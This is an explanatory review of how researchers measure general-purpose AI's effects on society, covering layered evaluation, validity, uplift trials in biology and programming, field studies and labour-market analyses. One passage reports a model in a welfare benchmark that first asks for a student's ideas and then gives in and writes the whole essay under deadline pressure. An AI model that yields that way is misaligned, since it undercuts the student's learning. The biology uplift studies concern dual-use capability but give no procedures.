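# Measuring the effects of general-purpose AI on society

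## What is measured, and why tests of a model alone fall short

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks. Examples include a chatbot that drafts letters and explains algebra, and an agent that operates a computer for its user. Developers and outside testers mostly examine such systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score a model's outputs. These scores describe the model but don't measure its downstream impact, meaning the changes it brings about for the people who use it, for their schools and employers, and for people who never use it.

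The impact of an AI system is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), and nobody can observe both. If a student writes essays with a chatbot for a term and gets better marks, the marks alone don't give the chatbot's impact, because they don't show how the same student would have done that term without it. The impact also depends on which performance one measures. Compared with a term of writing alone, using the chatbot probably improves the student's essays, but it may lower the student's mark on an unassisted exam at the end of term, because the chatbot did the work that would have taught the student something.

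Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, give this idea a formula. They define the utility of an AI system as

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

where $C$ is a list of indicators of what a particular person can do, for a particular goal, in a particular setting, at a particular time. The indicators might include the quality of decisions, retention, or transfer to new problems. Mondal and Bhardwaj prefer to keep the list as a list, since a single total can bury a loss in retention under a gain in speed. If the question is about help in the moment, $C_{\text{before}}$ is what the person can do unaided at that same moment. If it is about lasting change, $C_{\text{before}}$ is what the person could do before ever using the system.

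That last choice is a problem because students learn something in any term, so "after minus before" can be positive even if the chatbot slowed their learning. Estimating what they would have learned without the chatbot requires a comparison with similar students who didn't use it. Mondal and Bhardwaj do add a human-alone condition when they move from definition to measurement.

### Three layers, and one risk followed through them

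The layered scheme for evaluating AI in context comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Its central idea, borrowed from safety engineering, is that a complex system can fail even when every component passes its own test, because the failure arises from how the parts and the people interact. The scheme therefore separates three objects of study: what a model can do (capability), what happens when people use it (human interaction), and what changes in the society, economy or natural environment around it (systemic impact). Evaluators can work on all three at once.

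Misinformation shows why tests of a model alone fall short. At the capability layer, testers check a model's statements against sources such as Wikipedia, or count how often it repeats common falsehoods. The resulting error rate is a poor guide to who ends up misled. A factuality test counts one error for a generated video of a cat scuba diving, which fools nobody, and one error for a plausible false claim that reaches readers from a trusted source just before an election, which is far more dangerous.

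At the human-interaction layer, researchers run experiments with people. They test, for example, whether participants can tell synthetic text or video from the real thing, or whether reading AI-written arguments shifts their views on a policy. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-written misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. They also cite a finding that when a platform labels some content as fake, people may become more likely to believe unlabelled content. Inspecting a model's outputs could not have revealed this effect, which matters to anyone proposing labels as a remedy.

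The systemic layer covers public trust in news and institutions, the share of synthetic material in what people read, and the quality of shared sources of knowledge. One study that Weidinger and colleagues cite compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with more and less access to a generative AI system. They also describe how, in May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon led several news outlets to report a blast that had not happened and caused a brief dip in the US stock market. A capability test of the image generator would have shown that it could draw a realistic explosion, but would not have measured these effects on news outlets and the market.

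An evaluator who tests only the model cannot tell whether its false outputs lead people to false beliefs, and misses any effect that does not come from false outputs. For example, people who know that fakes are easy to make can dismiss genuine footage of wrongdoing. This harm could grow even if every chatbot answered factual questions correctly.

The outer layers also have drawbacks, which Weidinger and colleagues describe. Experiments usually involve few participants and miss small effects that add up across a population. Records of ordinary use seldom show what caused an effect. Evidence about whole societies comes after deployment, too late to guide the design of the model being studied. Capability tests therefore remain useful as an early indicator.

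### Three ways a measurement can go wrong

Researchers describe the weaknesses of a measurement as problems of validity. Authors divide validity into kinds in different ways, and the definitions below suit studies of impact.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what its makers intended it to capture. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test for harmful stereotypes in language models that relied on associations between pairs of words. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could lose marks for associating Norwegians with a food they eat.

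One precaution is to decide what to measure before choosing a metric. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how an organisation might do this, using the example of a rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. Managers might ask whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, and whether employees rely on it so heavily that they lose skills. These questions, about productivity and over-reliance, require different evidence, and measuring how accurately the tool ranks applicants would not answer either of them.

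Internal validity concerns whether the AI system caused the difference that a study found. Suppose the rail operator fills its vacancies faster after buying the tool, but it also hired two extra recruiters that month. The tool may have contributed nothing. Holmes and colleagues warn that evaluators can credit a model with results that stem from workflow or incentives. A randomised controlled trial guards against this mistake by choosing at random who gets the AI.

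A finding has external validity if it also holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. The standard cautionary example is the Epic sepsis model, hospital software that predicts a single condition and so is not general-purpose AI. It had done well in internal validation, yet Mondal and Bhardwaj report that it missed 67% of sepsis cases in deployment. General-purpose AI models also change every few months, so the results of even a flawless trial may apply to a product that nobody uses any more. Hospital software has this problem to a lesser degree.

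### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, developers, officials and members of civil society groups from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting agenda, the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), covers technical research but not policy research. It lists assessing and forecasting societal impacts among the most central goals of risk assessment.

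Song and colleagues call for field tests of AI's present effects on areas such as labour, education, privacy, polarisation and mental health. They include uplift studies among these tests, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. They consider uplift studies especially relevant to malicious use, such as planning a biological attack. They recommend prospective risk analysis for harms that have not yet occurred, using a family of structured methods familiar from nuclear safety and aviation.

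They propose that trials proceed as drug trials do, starting small and controlled, then widening step by step to real-world settings while watching for side effects. The comparison is sound as far as caution goes, but a developer may have replaced the chatbot before the second phase begins, whereas a drug remains the same molecule throughout its trials.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised the agenda after a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". They keep the passages on uplift studies and drug-style trials almost word for word, but are more critical of the state of the field. The 2025 text described the study of societal impacts as very challenging, and the revision adds that current research has left it "greatly under-emphasized".

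There is also new evidence that measuring AI's effects on society can reveal problems early. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. For mental health, they now want real-world trials with a cautious, staged rollout.

The other addition concerns people who do not use AI. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who do not use generative AI at 6.8 billion, and the number who do not use the internet at 3.7 billion, and want research to take account of them. One reason is fairness. Another is that usage logs and surveys of users omit these people, though AI may still affect them. For example, a job applicant who writes her own letter may compete with hundreds who had AI polish theirs. Such effects on non-users, called spillovers,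 can also distort a trial's results, because a control group that AI has already affected no longer shows what would have happened without AI. Effects on whole markets are especially hard to detect by comparing users with non-users.

### Where scores and usefulness part

Bengio and colleagues report consistent gaps between what benchmark scores imply AI agents can do and the real tasks the agents complete reliably. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 similar cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and attribute the gap to three evaluation practices.

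They call one of these proxy displacement, in which testers treat a convenient metric as though it were the goal. Code-writing systems that scored well on whether their programs ran correctly still introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of solutions. Temporal collapse is their term for mistaking assisted performance for lasting ability, as in the earlier example of the student with the chatbot. In several of their education cases, AI helped students finish the work at hand, but the evaluation either didn't test what they could later do alone or found no improvement in it. Distributional concealment happens when an average hides poor results for some people. In one case, students who started out weak learned less than their stronger peers.

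Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered these 28 examples of failure for a position paper, so the examples cannot show how often benchmarks mislead. Several involve older software that is not generative AI, including the sepsis model and COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal sentencing. The 40% figure comes from an early version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and does not indicate the error rate of current models. Still, the collection shows that high scores and poor results can coexist for identifiable reasons.

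A defender of benchmarks can reply that those were bad benchmarks, and that harder, cleaner tests would close the gap. Mondal and Bhardwaj agree that harder tests help, but say that making a test harder does not make fluent answers correct, and that a test taken in one sitting cannot measure learning over time. Their response to the objection about cost is weaker. They argue that harm in deployment costs more than evaluation would, which may be true but does not help a developer who must decide this month about a model that would be out of use before a year-long study ended.

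### A test suite for effects on people

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tried to build a benchmark for human welfare that kept the speed of benchmark testing. They drew 809 metrics from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. Each metric covers a behaviour that experts or earlier research link to benefit or harm, such as inviting users to examine their own reasoning or addressing them with pet names. A language model wrote three scenarios for every metric, each in a teenage and an adult version. A second model played the user for up to six turns, with instructions to push the model under test towards failure. A third model then judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

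The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one transcript, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but then gave in and wrote the entire essay, though it later refused to invent citations.

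Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations, and where several had rated the same ones, their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases. Pairs of experts agreed with each other less often, between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time on the four metrics with overlapping reviews. They agreed least on whether a model had supported the user's learning step by step, so the low scores for learning depend partly on a standard that experts disagree about. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it finished second.

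The larger limit is that no person used any of the models. Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluation at the human-interaction layer always requires human participants, because their experience is the subject of study. By that standard ImpactBench is a capability test, although its metrics concern what happens to people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call these metrics "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". They also warn against reading the failure rates as estimates for ordinary use, because the simulated users push the models to fail.

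The design also does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. A chatbot that writes a student's whole essay does more damage if the student would otherwise have written it than if they would have copied it from a website, but the transcript is the same in both cases.

The suite can put many models through the same situations before release and show where they behave differently. The share of harmful behaviours avoided ran from 29.8% for the weakest model to 68.4% for the strongest, a spread wide enough to suggest which behaviours deserve a proper trial. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want to use simulated users, in a similarly narrow role. Evaluators would first calibrate the simulation against data from real deployments, then use it only to explore how harms such as over-reliance might develop, never as sufficient grounds for certifying a system. For the learning metrics, calibration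 would mean giving real students the highest- and lowest-scoring models and testing the students some weeks later without any AI.

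## Uplift studies: trials of what people can do with AI

Uplift studies compare real people working with and without AI, which ImpactBench does not do. Most are randomised controlled trials. Despite the name, the uplift they measure can be zero or negative.

### A trial from start to finish

Between June and August 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether chatbots help untrained people do laboratory biology, including skills that someone could misuse. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the trial in enough detail to follow each step. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.)

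Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The novices worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Before the trial started, the researchers publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. With five tasks and many ways to score them, a researcher who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one on which the AI group did better.

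An independent statistician then randomly assigned people to two groups, using a public source of random numbers at times registered in advance so that nobody could secretly redo the draw. One group of 77 people had AI and the internet, and the other group of 76 had the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning their group.

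Keeping AI from the control group took more effort. Participants worked on laptops supplied by the study. For the internet group, the laptops and network blocked every known AI tool, including AI summaries in search results. They could read online forums but could not post, email or message.

Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together, so the people who judged and analysed the results were blind to who had used AI. The participants knew whether they were using AI, because a chatbot can't be swapped for a convincing placebo.

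The last step is the comparison, for which researchers have two usual measures. If $p_A$ is the success rate with AI and $p_C$ the rate in the control group, then

$$\text{difference in success rates} = p_A - p_C, \qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_A}{p_C}.$$

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.79.

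The two measures can give quite different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both have a risk ratio of 2, but the first adds one success per hundred attempts and the second adds forty. The ratio also can't be large when the control group does well. On cell culture, one of the five tasks, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. In fact, 68.8% of the AI group did, a ratio of 1.25.

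### Why the result does not show that AI had no effect

The risk ratio of 0.79 is based on only nine people who finished. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38, which would suggest a benefit instead of mild harm. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

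A larger trial would have narrowed that range. Suppose AI really doubled the success rate, from $p_1 = 0.066$ to $p_2 = 0.132$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling (the trial's "power"), with the customary two-sided 5% threshold for false alarms, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 320.$$

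Active Site had about 77 people per group. It had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Outside forecasters had also expected far more successes than occurred. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It gives a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this sort, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 86% that AI helped at least a little. They read this as a modest benefit and treat the upper end of the interval as a likely limit on uplift. That seems fair for novices with mid-2025 models, although they added the analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that the tasks have something in common. The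 AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people account for many of the steps and a person who gets stuck early is missing from all the later ones.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Many readers had taken the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot can't pass on, but bad answers were part of the barrier. In one task, participants had to make a choice on the computer before any hands-on work. The original scoring had 56 people in the AI group choosing correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. This 41% success rate may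 overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

### The same models on a written test

At about the same time, Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured a much larger uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

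Both studies used the frontier models of mid-2025, so the models can't explain the gap between their results. The study design may explain some of it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ten participants alternated between AI and no AI by a fixed rule instead of at random, and the researchers could not rule out that controls used AI elsewhere. Those flaws would have to be severe to produce a fourfold uplift where there was none.

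The likelier explanation is construct validity. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could produce correct answers about biology, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could do the laboratory work. A novice taking a written test can submit the model's answer unchanged, and many participants would have done better that way, since the models alone often outscored the novices who used them. In a laboratory, a novice still has to carry out the procedure. If the concern is what an untrained person could carry out, a written test measures only whether they know what to do.

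It helps to know how the AI does by itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. When AI alone scores highest, the measured uplift depends heavily on how far people trust the model, and it may change as they learn to trust it.

### Are novices the right people to test?

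Some critics of the Active Site trial think it tested the wrong group. They argue that people with laboratory experience need less help to become dangerous, so a model could make a real difference to experts well before it does to novices. A poor result among novices would therefore not rule out a serious risk from experts who use the model.

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concedes much of this. The trial addressed a single threat, a novice attempting laboratory work, and trials with experts are "essential" for others. Those trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work requires stricter oversight. The argument for starting with novices is that nobody agreed beforehand on how well they would do without AI. The trial measured this, so if a later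 trial finds an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, the result will be easier to interpret. This is a good defence of the trial, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about where the danger would first appear.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR's own trials involve people who routinely use AI. Between February and June 2025, it followed 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Randomising tasks instead of people allows each programmer's work with AI to be compared with their own work without it, so a small group yields more information.

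Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI from early 2025, the generation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* reports that predictions had put the gain at 24% to 40%, and that after finishing the work the programmers still thought AI had made them 20% faster.

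The programmers' estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points, which is a strong reason to distrust people's own estimates of their speed. METR knows of no other study that has compared such estimates with measured times for the same people and work, so the evidence for the size of the error comes from only 16 programmers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes the error partly to inexperience with the tools.

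Self-reported gains have grown since. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the claims of two of these people against published work, and judged both overstated.

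Gains in speed and value can differ even when everyone reports honestly, because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, finishing one of either per hour. AI then doubles the speed of coding only. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. But if the engineer keeps to four hours of each, the new day produces four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies in between, at 41% if value is the square root of documents times code changes. The more AI speeds up one kind of work, the more these measures differ, since people take on tasks that were never worth doing by hand.

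### Why METR distrusted its own repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that write code with little supervision. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined. The returning programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new programmers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but METR called the data an unreliable signal mainly for another reason.

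The design requires people to do about half their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many programmers didn't want to. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people too.

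For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. With AI, the whole list takes eight and a half hours, a saving of 15%. If the programmer withholds those three tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI, the trial includes only the other seven and measures no saving. Randomisation can't correct this, because the programmer removes the tasks before assignment.

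The study had other faults. Some programmers dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. People who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

A reanalysis of the published data by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits that reading. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were more often of this kind, including them would raise the average. The size of that increase is unknown, and TFD's calculation can't recover tasks that nobody submitted.

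### Measuring the models of 2026

METR has considered several redesigns. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade people to comply. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI, instead of splitting each person's tasks, would stop participants from keeping certain tasks out of the no-AI condition, but it would make recruitment harder and require more participants. Researchers could also set the task themselves.

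METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of that last idea, which avoids the problem of refusal by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two 2026 models on one task with an easily measured result. It doesn't show the uplift over working without AI, which METR's earlier trials set out to measure.

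Researchers have had to estimate that quantity indirectly. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then under a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Others at METR disagree. The figure is also lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, as probably happened in the early-2025 trial.

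METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on company records, staff surveys and interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. That share is a judgement, because there was no group working without AI for comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little they can use to check that judgement.

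### Troubles peculiar to AI trials, and the proposed remedies

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. They sorted the problems these people reported into nine groups and judged only one specific to AI: the system being tested can change during the trial. One interviewee's team found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, with no notice or change of name. If everyone gets the change at once, the comparison between groups still holds, but the result describes a product that changed partway through. If some participants get it before others, the comparison becomes less reliable.

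Active Site deliberately added new models during its study, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended. Its result therefore reflects the frontier models available that summer rather than any single model. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. That would solve the problem of models changing partway through, but it depends on the goodwill of companies whose products are being judged.

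People in the control group may use AI anyway. This is a more familiar problem, but it is made worse by how easy AI is to get. Suppose 40% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift shrinks from 20 points to 15. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Besides blocking sites, interviewees suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Spillovers, such as tips from a colleague who has AI, are harder to detect, and the main defence is to keep the groups apart.

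Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Interviewees for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, said that people with access often use it less than researchers expect, though some rely on it too much. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, despite four hours of training. Such underuse is a flaw in a study of the worst case, which should train participants thoroughly because real attackers would have months to practise. A study of what typical novices do now should let them use AI as they normally would.

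*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) is the most detailed remedy so far. Its 33 guidelines cover keeping the model version fixed, monitoring control groups, and randomising whole teams where members would otherwise share AI. Researchers who use its template for stating results must name the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period, which would prevent headlines such as "AI slows programmers down". Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

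For new claims about AI's impact, the guidelines replace the usual 5% threshold for false alarms with 0.5%, which would make trials more expensive. In the earlier example of a doubling from 6.6%, the number of people needed per group rises from about 320 to about 540. The stricter rule makes sense in a young field, where one false result can distort a whole literature, but the Active Site trial already cost $1.9 million. Its senior author, writing for METR, notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmark tests, instead of running one for every release.

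Rules about how trials are conducted or reported can't make people work without AI if they refuse to. Paskov and colleagues don't include this problem in their nine groups, probably because they finished their interviews in August 2025, the month METR's second trial began. One suggestion from the interviews does help. Companies often release a tool to staff or customers in stages because they can't supply everyone at once, and the people still waiting can serve as the control group without giving anything up. By now, though, most of them will already be using last year's AI while they wait.

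## Field studies: effects in daily life and at work

Field studies examine AI as people ordinarily use it, on tasks they choose for themselves. Some are also randomised experiments. In mid-2026, for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices. The control group gave up AI for one day, rather than not at all, so that its members would be less likely to guess the hypothesis or drop out.

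Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small change, equivalent to moving someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th if loneliness scores follow a bell curve. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also reported seeing people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. Their time spent socialising also rose more on average, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The gap in socialising time widened over the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues detected no change in working hours or general mood.

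About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Asking a chatbot instead of a person is therefore a likelier explanation for the effect than using ChatGPT as a companion. In their written answers, some of the two-week group described going to relatives for recipes or to colleagues for ideas. Only 7.7% of the answers mentioned such substitution, though, and 42% described little or no change in social life. The effect was larger for people who had held an account longer but no larger for people who used AI more each day, which doesn't fit well with the theory that time with a chatbot simply displaces time with friends.

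Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and they rated their own loneliness and counted their own contacts. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, probably because the one-day group could earn only $5.71 for complying while the two-week group could earn $80. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the experiment would exaggerate the harm from AI. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropouts and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for measured differences. Everyone in the study had also used ChatGPT for at least a month and was willing to stop for $40 a week, so the result may not hold for new users or for people so reliant on AI that they would have refused the money.

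### What usage records show

Developers hold conversation records from far more people than any experiment could recruit. A developer can sort these conversations without staff reading each one by removing identifying details and having a language model label each conversation by purpose, so that analysts see only totals. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) sorted more than 1.1 million conversations. The largest categories were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%), while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%.

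Anthropic publishes a similar record, the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with its model Claude to a standard US list of the tasks in each occupation. Claude also classifies conversations by whether the user handed a task over to the model ("automation") or worked on it with the model ("augmentation"). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses four releases of the index, from March 2025 to April 2026. The last three also cover requests that customers' own software sends to Claude. Use varies widely between occupations. In the March 2025 data, the average occupation in the most automated group accounted for 0.73% of conversations, compared with 0.05% for the average occupation in the least automated group.

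Usage logs don't measure impact, because they don't record what people would have done without ChatGPT. If someone asks it for a recipe, the log doesn't show whether they would otherwise have asked a relative, searched the web or ordered food. Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT had an effect on loneliness among people whose pattern of use was much the same as in the logs. An analyst with only the logs would probably have expected little effect, since so few conversations concern relationships.

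Public posts can fill part of this gap, because people use them to describe how they feel about the product. Dai and colleagues (2026) relied on such posts for the early warning about emotional dependence on ChatGPT. People who post about ChatGPT are an unusual group, so researchers can't estimate from their posts how common dependence is. But researchers can use the posts to spot a problem early enough to design a proper study of it.

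### Estimating effects on jobs without an experiment

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to half an economy. Economists instead compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, where exposure means roughly the share of a job's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. Software development is highly exposed and construction is not. Such jobs differed long before ChatGPT, so economists compare how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

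$$\text{estimated effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})$$

Here $E$ is employment in the more exposed jobs and $L$ is employment in the less exposed ones. Suppose a town has 1,000 young people working in each group in 2022. By 2026, 900 work in the more exposed jobs and 1,050 in the less exposed ones. The estimated effect is $-100 - 50 = -150$ jobs.

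The method assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. If employers had hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and exposed employment would have fallen to 940 even without AI, then AI's effect is a loss of 40 jobs, not 150. Economists can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in the years before AI arrived.

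The same method works for comparing people who adopt AI with people who don't. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. The chatbot users already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so a simple comparison would have wrongly attributed the difference to chatbots. Once Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted the earlier gap, no difference in earnings remained.

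### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

These two studies seem to disagree about whether AI is costing young people jobs.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Data | US payroll records, 3.5 to 5 million employees a month | Survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, matched to official pay records |
| Last month covered | June 2026 | December 2024 |
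| Comparison | More exposed and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters of chatbots |
| Young workers | Employment in exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs | No detectable difference at workplaces that encourage chatbots |
| Pay | Little difference in base pay | Any average effect on earnings is below 2% |

The American figure of 19% compares young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other occupations. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.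 Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a description, not a causal estimate, with good reason. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen by about 30 percentage points since its 2020 peak, relative to the least exposed jobs, but 13 of those points only reverse the boom. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from 18 points to 9. The market for graduates could have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI could be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

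The payroll firms may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024 they show a gap of 13 points, while a large national survey shows a gap of about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) supports the general direction with official employment records. It finds that young people's employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired less.

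The best evidence that AI is involved comes from the Anthropic index. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand tasks over to Claude. It fell about 10 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in automation, or 8 points using later releases of the index. Augmentation had no clear relation to employment. Neither the pandemic boom nor interest rates would obviously produce that pattern.

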